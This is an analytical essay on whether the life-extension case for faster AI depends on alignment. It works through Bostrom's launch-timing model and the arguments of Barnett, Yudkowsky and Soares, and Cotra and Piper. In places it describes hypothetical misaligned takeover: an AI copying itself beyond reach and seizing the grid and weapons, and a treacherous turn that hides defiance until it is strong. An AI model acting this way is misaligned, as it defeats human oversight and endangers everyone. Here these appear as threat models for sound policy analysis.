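# Whether the life-extension case for faster AI depends on the AI being aligned

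## The argument that faster AI would save people alive today

The life-extension case for faster AI is the argument that society should develop advanced AI sooner because it could cure disease and slow or reverse ageing in time to benefit people alive today. Supporters point to the number of people who die every day and measure the harm of delay in lives lost. Critics answer that an AI built in haste may escape its developers' control and kill the people who hoped to gain from it. Acceleration here means making advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, or declining to delay it, so the argument applies to governments considering a pause as well as to investors funding data centres.

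Most statements of the case assume that the AI will do what its makers want. The case may not need that assumption, because an AI could disobey its makers, take power from them and still leave people alive, perhaps with better medicine than they have now.

### Four terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, including biomedical research. For example, a superintelligent system could work out how to regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, then design the therapy and plan its trials, faster and better than the best human laboratories.

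An AI is aligned if it does what people intend. If a health ministry tells an AI to reduce deaths from heart disease, an aligned system would look for treatments, while a misaligned one might alter the death records to show fewer deaths.

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. In one imagined scenario, a company lets its AI run its data centres and factories. The AI copies itself to machines outside the company's reach, and by the time a government tries to switch it off, it controls the power grid and the weapons the government would need.

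The person-affecting view, in the narrow sense used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, human extinction next year would be terrible because some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and the absence of later generations would add nothing to the loss. The impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future. Since there could be vastly many of them, their absence would make up most of the loss. The life-extension case is made from the person-affecting view, and its benefit is the life-extension payoff, meaning the extra years of life that people now alive would gain from AI-driven medicine.

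### How many people die, and of what

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, without superintelligence, 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other misfortunes. That is about 62 million deaths a year.

Official figures support his number, though it is slightly low for the current year. The latest UN estimates and projections are in *World Population Prospects 2024*. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) reproduces its yearly figures, which show 61.7 million deaths in 2023 and a projected 63.6 million in 2026, or about 174,000 a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) uses the same UN data and gives 63 million for 2025. The World Health Organization's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for 2023, 61 million, or about 167,000 a day.

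Annual deaths will rise as the world's population ages. The UN projects 67.8 million in 2030 and 91.9 million in 2050. The 2026 figure equals 7.67 deaths per 1,000 people, or roughly one person in 130.

Bostrom also writes that most people who die today die from "age-related and other medical issues", a category somewhat broader than old age. The WHO fact sheet supports this broader claim. Ischaemic heart disease killed 9.5 million people in 2023, stroke 6.8 million and dementia 2.1 million. Eight of the ten leading causes of death were noncommunicable diseases, and those eight accounted for 47% of all deaths. WHO's *Noncommunicable diseases*, an undated overview, attributes 74% of deaths to noncommunicable diseases overall. But these are not always diseases of old age. WHO counts about 18 million deaths a year from them among people younger than 70.

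*Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the narrow claim. It sorts 304 diseases and injuries into four groups by the ages at which they do most harm, regardless of biological cause. In one group, which includes heart disease, type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and dementia, the burden rises more or less steadily with age. This group accounts for most of the risk of death worldwide. Ashwin and colleagues calculate that eliminating it would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, compared with 5.3 years for the other three groups combined.

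Age-related disease is the dominant cause of death, though less so in low-income countries, where seven of the ten leading causes are still communicable diseases, according to the WHO fact sheet. But deaths are shifting towards older ages. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or above, up from 17% in 1995.

### The argument in five premises

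Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most people now alive will die of ageing or disease within decades.
2. Superintelligence could prevent this.
3. Whoever controls the superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, would in fact use it to do so.
4. Each year of delay loses the people who die in that year.
5. The added risk from moving faster is smaller than this gain.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have an average of about 40 years left, and the mortality figures show what most of them will die of.

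The second is a claim about capability. Bostrom's sources for it include a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The size of the benefit depends on what "prevent" covers. Ashwin and colleagues find that even eliminating every age-related disease would raise average life expectancy to only a little above 90, because older people would still die of other causes, such as infections. Anyone who hopes to live for centuries must therefore assume that AI will also keep old bodies as resistant to death as young ones.

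The third premise is separate from the second because a cure can exist without reaching the people who need it. Doctors have had effective treatments for malaria, tuberculosis and diarrhoeal disease for decades, yet WHO still lists all three among the leading causes of death in low-income countries. The obstacles there are human ones, such as poverty and weak health systems. Superintelligence could add another, because a system that has taken power for its own purposes may have no reason to provide human medicine. If the system instead does what people intend, and they intend to cure disease, the cure will reach as many people as human institutions can deliver it to. Whether anyone receives the cure may therefore depend on the AI being aligned.

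The fourth premise assumes that delaying AI by a year delays the cures by a full year. This assumption is weaker if something other than AI limits how soon the cures arrive. Bostrom himself notes, when discussing systems just short of full capability, that many medical innovations must go through long clinical trials and then need more time to reach people worldwide. If trials or factory capacity are the limit, part of a delay in AI would not postpone the cures. The premise also counts every death in the year as one the new medicine would have prevented, although the official totals include road accidents and killings.

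Alignment may matter again at the fifth premise, this time because a misaligned AI would be dangerous. Supporters of delay want time for safety research, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend and to test whether they do. Much of the added risk of speed is the risk of launching a superintelligence before that work has succeeded. The weight of that risk against the lives lost to delay then depends on how much an extra year of research would lower the chance of a takeover, and on what a takeover would do to the people alive when it happened.

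### From *Astronomical Waste* to the debate of 2026

The tension between speed and safety predates today's AI industry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with what is lost by delaying technology in general. Assuming that each of the roughly ten trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, he concluded that every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. It seems to follow that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, no matter whose, should push for speed.

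Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might speed up or delay space settlement by years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that settlement would make possible, while a catastrophe that prevents settlement would lose all of it. He reckoned that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. On the impersonal view, safety therefore takes priority over speed whenever the two conflict.

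Bostrom then asked what follows for someone with person-affecting commitments. If nobody now alive will live to see the galaxy settled, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He considered that a disaster on the same broad scale as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes below, say, 1%. If people now alive might reach an immensely long life, they could miss it either because humanity goes extinct or because they die of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian must weigh both risks, and so has a reason for speed that the impersonal utilitarian lacks.

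Bostrom's 2003 version of the view also counted people who will come to exist, but he explained in a note why this differs little from counting only the living. Almost any large choice changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and therefore which people will exist. As a result, hardly any particular future person is better or worse off because of the choice.

The UN death rate can be used to estimate how much the two views differ. Suppose that a failed launch kills everyone, that a successful one gives the same very long life to everyone still alive, and that the few years before launch count for little. About 0.77% of living people then die of ordinary causes during each year of delay. When the risk of failure is small, reducing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months. At a 50% risk, the same reduction is worth about two and a half years, because people who die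 while waiting would have had only an even chance of being saved. On the impersonal view, it is worth a delay of ten million years. This calculation is rough and valid only for short delays, but no refinement will close so large a gap.

According to Bostrom, most formal work on the trade-off in the two decades after 2003 took the impersonal perspective. A partial exception is a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner accepts far more total risk if the AI also lowers ordinary mortality.

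Bostrom returned to the person-affecting side in his 2026 paper, partly in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Other critics had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas people who forgo superintelligence go on dying. He prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery may kill the patient, but without it the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up until it is fatal, and that risk continues during any wait for a better surgeon. He does not claim that the analysis supports any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong in addition to the deaths it would cause.

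### Three outcomes for people now alive

The surgery comparison allows only for recovery or death, but superintelligence could also turn out misaligned and leave people alive.

Supporters of acceleration hope for aligned success, in which superintelligence does what people intend and its medicine reaches people alive today in time to extend their lives. The opposite extreme is extinction, in which everyone loses both those extra years and the decades they could otherwise have expected to live.

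A misaligned takeover that leaves people alive falls between these two cases, and how long the survivors live would depend largely on medicine. The AI might leave them alone or keep them alive without giving them new treatments, so that they age and die much as people do now. Or it might treat them, or leave them free to develop treatments for ageing and disease themselves. In the conclusion of his 2026 paper, Bostrom calls it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

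An impersonal utilitarian has less reason to dwell on the middle outcome, in which humans lose control of the future but survive. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk includes events that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life as well as those that destroy it, so a permanent loss of control could well qualify even if nobody died. For someone who counts only people now alive, the same event might shorten lives by a few years, by several centuries, or not at all.

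## Two ways the payoff can depend on alignment

The claim that the life-extension case depends on alignment can mean two things. The first, the payoff claim, is that the extra years arrive only if the AI is aligned, because a misaligned one would provide no medicine. The second, the odds claim, is that the argument for speed works only if alignment is likely, because nobody should hurry into a gamble that will probably fail. The payoff claim can be true even if the odds claim is false.

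### A lottery for extra years

Suppose someone with 40 years left to live can enter a lottery in which winning brings 1,000 years of healthy life and losing brings immediate death. Winning stands for aligned success, and losing for a misaligned takeover that kills everyone. The payoff claim is true here by design, since only winners gain any years.

If the chance of winning is q, a ticket gives an average of q × 1,000 years of life. Entering raises the person's expected years of life whenever q is above 40/1,000, or 4%. At a 25% chance, the ticket gives an average of 250 years, more than six times the 40 years the person gives up, even though they have a 75% chance of dying. The odds claim is therefore false in this lottery.

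It would be close to true if the prize were small. If winning brought 50 years instead of 1,000, the chance of winning would have to exceed 40/50, or 80%. Bostrom tolerates high risk because he applies the same arithmetic to a prize even larger than 1,000 years. The penalty for losing also matters. If losers still lived out their 40 years, any chance of winning would make the ticket worth having.

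A sensible person might care about more than expected years. They could refuse a 75% chance of death however many years they would gain on average. With AI, everyone shares a single draw, so a loss would also kill the entrant's children and friends.

The lottery also compares entering with never entering, whereas the argument for speed is about when to enter. Even if entering is well worth it, waiting can be better. Suppose that safety research could raise the chance of winning from 25% to 26%, a relative gain of 4%. At the current death rate of about 0.77% a year, deaths among those waiting would take about five years to cancel that gain.

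### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that acceleration would benefit billions of people alive today through faster medical progress and greater prosperity. Much of his post responds to longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future.

Barnett argues that nobody can predict effects billions of years ahead, since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. He also thinks the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could permanently end intelligent life on Earth, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build their own civilisation. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the same people stand to gain from better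 medicine, so he weighs the risk to them against that benefit.

A commenter, Denkenberger, objected that this works only if a future run by AIs would be worth the same as one run by humans to within one part in a billion. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover today may only delay the loss of human control, and that the delay would be brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger answered that the stakes would still be enormous if humans had even a tiny chance of keeping control permanently. Their disagreement matters a great deal on the impersonal view but hardly at all on the person-affecting view.

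In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Barnett (MatthewJBar) also objected on moral grounds that if more than 10²³ potential people each carry significant weight, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing. He called that "a ghastly moral stance" and said he would reject it even if he thought acceleration was riskier than he does. But he kept this objection separate from his own case for speed, which he admitted depends "in large part on the risk being low".

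Barnett accepts something like the odds claim, at least for his own version of the argument. This may be because of how large he thinks the benefits are. In a short forum post, he described the benefits of AI as "commensurate with the downside potential of existential risks". Taken literally, that means the gain from winning is about as large as the loss from losing, so the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is better than even. As rough limits, he has suggested that acceleration is the pragmatic personal choice for people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%, and that a confident belief that the risk is above 50% would be a reason to delay. The 1,000-year lottery, by comparison, would justify a risk of up to 96%.

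In his January post, Barnett says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both judgments fit the mortality figures. At the small-risk rate of about 16 months of delay per percentage point, a ten-point cut would justify a delay of about 13 years, and a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by between seven and eight points. But Barnett overstates the number of deaths. He says nearly a billion people would die of disease and age-related decline during a ten-year delay, whereas the UN projections imply a little under 700 million deaths from all causes.

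These examples leave a wide gap between them, so the practical question is how much safety a year of delay would add. Barnett thinks it would add very little. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as people used them and fixed the faults they found, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern. He writes that current models already behave well in the vast majority of conversations, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is a deception. An earlier list of his views included scepticism about the "treacherous turn", the idea that a misaligned AI would cooperate while it was weak and rebel once it was strong enough to win. Evidence from ordinary use is hard to interpret, however, because an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would both behave well while humans could still switch them off. Barnett replies that a bare logical possibility is a poor basis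 for policy.

Barnett also thinks a pause would delay more than medical progress. He compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too.

Barnett skips the payoff claim at one step in his January post. He observes that nearly every story in which AI kills everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI, and that such an AI could do just as much good. His example is molecular nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom that might rival living cells. In Yudkowsky's scenario AI uses it to wipe out humanity, but Barnett writes that it could "just as easily" cure ageing. This is plausible as a claim about capability, and it supports the life-extension argument's second premise, that superintelligence could prevent most deaths, but not its third, that the AI or its controllers would use it that way. A commenter named Aaron made much the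 same objection. He wrote that curing ageing is a specific goal, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale. On that view, the two uses are equally easy only for an AI that already does what people want.

### *The costs of caution*

Someone can also accept the whole medical promise and still want to slow down. *The costs of caution*, a post by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper on their blog Planned Obsolescence, responds to a critic of calls for a moratorium on AI. He had asked anyone who had a terminal illness, or whose loved one did, to raise a hand if they could not wait for the moratorium to end.

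The essay argues that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of today's deaths. Biomedical research has tens of thousands of top scientists, but AI systems able to do their work could supply hundreds of millions of researchers, each significantly better than any human. It concludes that someone who expects a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such systems arriving.

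All of this assumes that the AI researchers work on what people want cured. The essay states this assumption when it promises the medicine of later centuries only "if it goes well", so it accepts the payoff claim without arguing for it.

The essay nevertheless argues against speeding up AI. One of the two writers has grandparents in their nineties and says that hastening advanced AI may be the grandparents' best chance of living more than a few years longer. That writer still wants development to slow down, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seems too high. A footnote adds that this judgement assumes little progress on building such systems safely, and that much more time would be a reason for optimism. The essay gives no probabilities, so we can't tell whether its conclusion would hold if we counted only expected years of life for people alive today. The conclusion may rest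 partly on the catastrophe being irreversible, which matters much less on the person-affecting view.

### "Exactly the same people"

Soares and Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, reject the idea that delaying such AI leads to more deaths. They agree that it could bring cures for cancer and ageing far sooner, and say that delay would lead to more deaths except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people".

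They thus accept the second premise of the life-extension argument, that a superintelligence could cure ageing, but deny the third, that one built in a hurry would do so. The fourth premise, that each year of delay loses the people who die in that year, then fails too, because an earlier launch would have killed them anyway.

This is exactly right only if launching superintelligence is also certain to lead to a misaligned takeover, and the takeover is certain to kill everyone. Let p be the probability that the launch leads to such a takeover, and let f be the expected share of living people who die if one happens. Anyone alive at the launch then has a p × f chance of dying in the takeover, which equals 1 only if p and f both equal 1.

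Suppose that a launch leads to a takeover with probability p = 0.9 and otherwise to aligned success. If a takeover kills everyone, someone who would die within a year without a launch has a 90% chance of dying in the takeover and a 10% chance of a very long life, which waiting would not offer. If a takeover kills half of humanity, the chance of dying in it falls to 45%. The person also has a 45% chance of surviving under the AI's control, and how long they then live depends on whether the survivors get medicine.

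Yudkowsky has long asserted that misalignment is close to certain and would kill everyone. In TIME in March 2023, he wrote that if people build superintelligence, "we are all going to die". As Bostrom reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, and as far worse than a death sentence for all of humanity. Bostrom notes that people sentenced to death in the United States survive for an average of about 22 years after the initial sentence, and that the state eventually executes only 16% of them.

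Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and says one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. The same people die in both cases, but at different times. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, everyone alive at launch, including the healthy, would lose their remaining decades and gain nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish people who don't believe in the danger from people who accept that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still want to take the gamble. They criticize the second group most harshly, calling this madness. This is the odds claim in its plainest form, but low odds alone do not establish it. As the lottery shows, a bet that will probably be lost can still offer more expected years than not betting.

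Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that "now or never" is a false dichotomy, because people could take the time to build superintelligence properly and meanwhile pursue other ways of saving the sick. They compare the gambler to someone who finds high altitude uncomfortable and jumps off a cliff instead of looking for a path down. If they are right, the gambler is taking a bad bet when a better one is available. Someone who accepts a high value of p can then still reject haste, provided that waiting lowers p.

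### Who has agreed to the gamble

Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families and countrymen either.

The few people who have volunteered answers disagree, and they are not a representative sample. The critic of the moratorium spoke up for terminally ill people who want faster AI. A commenter on *The costs of caution* had thought about the question while their wife was dying, and still concluded that the balance favoured caution even if people like her would not benefit. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, gives his age as 58 and worries about whether AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He finds the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent".

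Commenters on Bostrom's paper raised a similar objection to his surgery comparison. They said that patients decide about their own operations, whereas in his model the decision is left to a planner who adds up years of healthy life. They added that people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that his paper does consider people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, and that concern for elderly parents favours moving sooner.

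Lack of consent is also an objection to a pause, since a government that delayed AI would not have asked every patient who might have been cured. But the two cases differ if exposing people to a new danger requires their consent in a way that failing to rescue them does not.

### Harming people or failing to help them

The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) disputes the common accusation that, if AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die". In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, advocates of faster AI made the stronger accusation that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions of people.

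An opponent replied that delaying a cure does not harm anyone in the usual sense. A cancer patient can sue the factory that released the carcinogen, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure or the agency that turned down the research grant.

Barnett answered that someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint to stop a life-saving operation harms the patient, and that a government does the same when it forcibly prevents AI companies from speeding up medicine. The opponent agreed about the gunman but rejected the comparison, arguing that a patient on the operating table has a claim on the surgeon, whereas people generally have no right to discoveries that scientists have not yet made.

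Barnett thought the lawsuits were irrelevant, because what matters is whether a death is a harm that policy should try to prevent. The opponent then conceded that people who die for lack of a cure suffer a harm, but said that the disease, rather than the regulator, is responsible for it. The opponent preferred to speak of a "cost" in lives, as Bostrom does.

People usually demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to prevent harm, so the choice of word affects how much each side has to prove. If a pause harms the sick, its supporters must meet the higher standard, but so must a company that launches a system that might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Barnett, who elsewhere calls himself a consequentialist, finds the distinction between causing and allowing harm unconvincing. Anyone who shares that view need only compare the expected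 gains and losses of life, so the gunman example does not strengthen the case for speed.

The surgeon's operation also endangers only the patient. Another commenter had raised this problem, saying that blocking a cure counts as harming the patient only if developing it poses no serious threat to others. In reply, Barnett acknowledged how much his case depends on the risk being low.

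## Bostrom's model and where misalignment enters it

The acceptable risk depends on how many years people stand to gain and how fast waiting would make a launch safer. Bostrom tries to calculate both in his 2026 paper, guided by his comparison with heart surgery. A patient has to ask how much longer and better life would be after a successful operation, how much a distant benefit is worth, how much risk is tolerable, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom starts with the extra years alone and then adds the other considerations.

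### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At a constant yearly risk, the average remaining life is one divided by that risk, which here is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Half of the population would die within about 970 years, and a few people would live for several thousand.

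If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of that. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill healthy young people now. But doubling it to 2,800 years raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%. It matters far more whether the AI can treat ageing. If it adds only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

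Life might also become better after a successful launch. The general limit, which allows for this, is 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0), where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q0 and q1 are the value of a year of life before and after. If a year of life after the launch is worth two years now, the limit for the 60-year case rises from 33% to 67%.

### When to launch

Like the lottery, the 97% limit takes no account of the option to wait. In his timing model, Bostrom assumes that safety research steadily lowers the risk. After a delay of t years, the probability that a launch kills everyone is

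p0·e^(−rt),

where p0 is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. A starting risk of 50% then falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

The average number of years that people alive today can expect is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The fraction (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 is the average number of years people live before the launch. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 so that people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, which means 2.5% of them die each year. The factor e^(−m0·t) is the share of people still alive at the launch, 1 − p0·e^(−rt) is the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/m1 is the 1,400 years they gain if it does.

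Waiting a little longer makes success more likely, but some people die in the meantime. These two effects balance when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If the risk is above that level, it is better to wait, and if it is below, it is better to launch at once. The best delay is therefore the time the risk takes to fall that far:

t* = (1/r)·ln(p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)).

With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, research lowers the risk to the balance point of 18.6% after 9.4 years. An immediate launch would give people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years would raise the average to 910, because the launch would be much safer, even though about 21% of people would die first. Waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 6%, but 39% of people would die before the launch, and the average would drop to 813.

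The best delays for other cases, in Bostrom's timing model, are as follows.

| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
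| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

One cell differs from the published table. For a 95% risk and 1% progress, Bostrom prints 14.3 years, the same as in the neighbouring cell, but his formula gives 31.4.

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but worthwhile progress. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, the deaths during a long wait outweigh the gain in safety. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk, but never launching is best at 99%.

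These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom's model assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real rate of about 0.77%. People can have 40 years left on average and still die at a low rate now, since most of them will die when they are old. Bostrom's constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next decade, which overstates the harm of waiting. With a rate of 0.77%, the best delay in the 50% case grows from 9.4 years to about 20. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the right figure is still well above nine years.

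### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, typically 3% a year. At that rate, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years at full value, and a 40-year life about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk of death at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The tolerance for near-certain death therefore comes largely from giving distant centuries full weight.

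In the timing model, discounting makes waiting more attractive. It raises the best delay in the 50% case from 9.4 years to 11.3. The change is much larger when safety progress is only 1% a year. In Bostrom's tables, discounting then changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If each later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years. But a bigger prize can shorten the wait only so far, because people also want to maximise their chance of receiving it. Without discounting, raising the prize from 1,400 years of life to a million would shorten the original delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

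Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although it leaves their average remaining years unchanged. To model this, he makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so accepting the coin flip is worse than declining it. The best delay in the 50% case rises again, from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is 20.6%.

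So a cautious person in this model still accepts a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. But the exponent reflects how people value the length of their own lives, so it cannot represent a wish for their family or humanity to survive.

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the growth model in which AI carries a yearly risk of extinction, helps explain why medical benefits make such large risks look acceptable. According to Bostrom, Jones's result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who are already rich gain little from becoming richer and would lose everything by dying, so growth alone justifies little risk. Extra years of life keep their value better, so the planner accepts much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. The danger in both models is extinction, although Jones's risk builds up for as long as the AI runs and Bostrom's comes all at once.

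The best launch date also differs from person to person. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left, so Bostrom thinks they should prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the delay. He rejects the view that life is like a cup, full at about 70, after which more years add little. That view would favour waiting, since the young would have most to lose. One of his reasons for rejecting it is that old people themselves seem to disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

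### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a superintelligence they could deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. In Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In Phase 2, they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for faults, and use it to speed up their work.

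He therefore assumes a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2. In his scenarios, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, which cuts it almost in half. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

Suppose the starting risk is 50%, Phase 1 lasts five years, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The risk is then 39% when the system is ready. In Bostrom's table, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 20%. If the decision-maker could also shorten Phase 1, it would be best to skip all five years and still pause for 1.3. The system would then launch at a risk of 26%, 3.7 years earlier than with a full Phase 1 and no pause. Compared with a full Phase 1 and the same pause, it would launch five years earlier, with an extinction risk about six percentage points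 higher.

Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The advice supports acceleration only until the system is ready, and it does not hold at higher risks. If the starting risk in the same example is 80%, the best plan is to use all five years of Phase 1 and then pause for another 2.2 years.

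Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on a pause, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says any such lead is currently a few months, which might cover the 0.3 years of fastest progress but not the full 1.3 years. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to cooperate, and he fears that a government moratorium could push work into the military or become permanent.

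### Whether delay buys safety

The choice of r determines most of these results, and Bostrom gives no source for the rates he tries. They range from zero to 99% a year, and he says some may be unrealistically extreme. His argument for a burst of progress in Phase 2 is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from its predecessors. But he does not measure the rate, and doing so would be hard because it describes a fall in the probability of something that has never happened.

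Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two" in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. We can use Bostrom's equation to calculate how much such a delay would have to reduce the risk. If the risk of a launch is 20%, waiting two years raises average life expectancy only if it cuts the risk to about 16%, which requires safety progress (r) of roughly 10% a year. At the real death rate of 0.77%, a fall to just under 19% would be enough. That is a modest requirement, and Amodei's call suggests that at least one person who builds these systems thinks more time would help, though we can't infer the value of r from his opinion.

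Others in the debate would choose very different numbers. If Barnett is right that a pause would add very little safety, r is close to zero during the pause, and at any moderate risk the best choice in the model is to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares would start from a risk close to 100%, and someone who did so could accept Bostrom's equations and still support a ban. At a 99% risk, his table gives a wait of 35.5 years if progress is 1% a year, and if there is no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

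Progress may also depend on the kind of delay. Bostrom warns that if developers stop building large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in capability that is more dangerous than a gradual increase would have been. The risk would then rise during the delay, which the formula p0·e^(−rt) does not allow.

### Where misalignment enters

In all of these models, after a launch either everyone still alive gets the new medicine or everyone dies. Misalignment matters only as a cause of death, so the equation for E(t) has no term for an AI that takes power and leaves people alive.

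Bostrom touches on this possibility in two places near the end of the paper. He defines P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and adds in footnote 21 that it could more generally mean the expected share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. He also writes that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could exceed the highest tolerable P(doom), "plausibly as high as 100%", because some people might survive a takeover.

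The reasoning appears to be that the 97% limit applies to p × f, the chance of a takeover multiplied by the share of people it would kill. If a takeover would kill, say, 90% of people, then p × f is only 90% when p is 100%, so misalignment would seem tolerable even if it were certain.

But the limit of 97% assumes that everyone who doesn't die gets 1,400 years. That follows if the only alternative to death is aligned success, but not if some survivors live under a misaligned AI. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over and would kill half of humanity if it did. The expected share who die is 25%, and footnote 21 would let us put that number into the formula. The formula would then give the other 75% the full payoff, even though a third of them would be living under the misaligned AI.

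Bostrom does not say whether these survivors would get medicine. Footnote 22, which supports his remark about 100%, cites Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt only on whether everyone would die. If the survivors got no medicine and lived out their 40 years, a launch certain to be misaligned could not raise anyone's life expectancy. The remark therefore holds only if the AI treats the survivors, or at least lets them develop treatments themselves.

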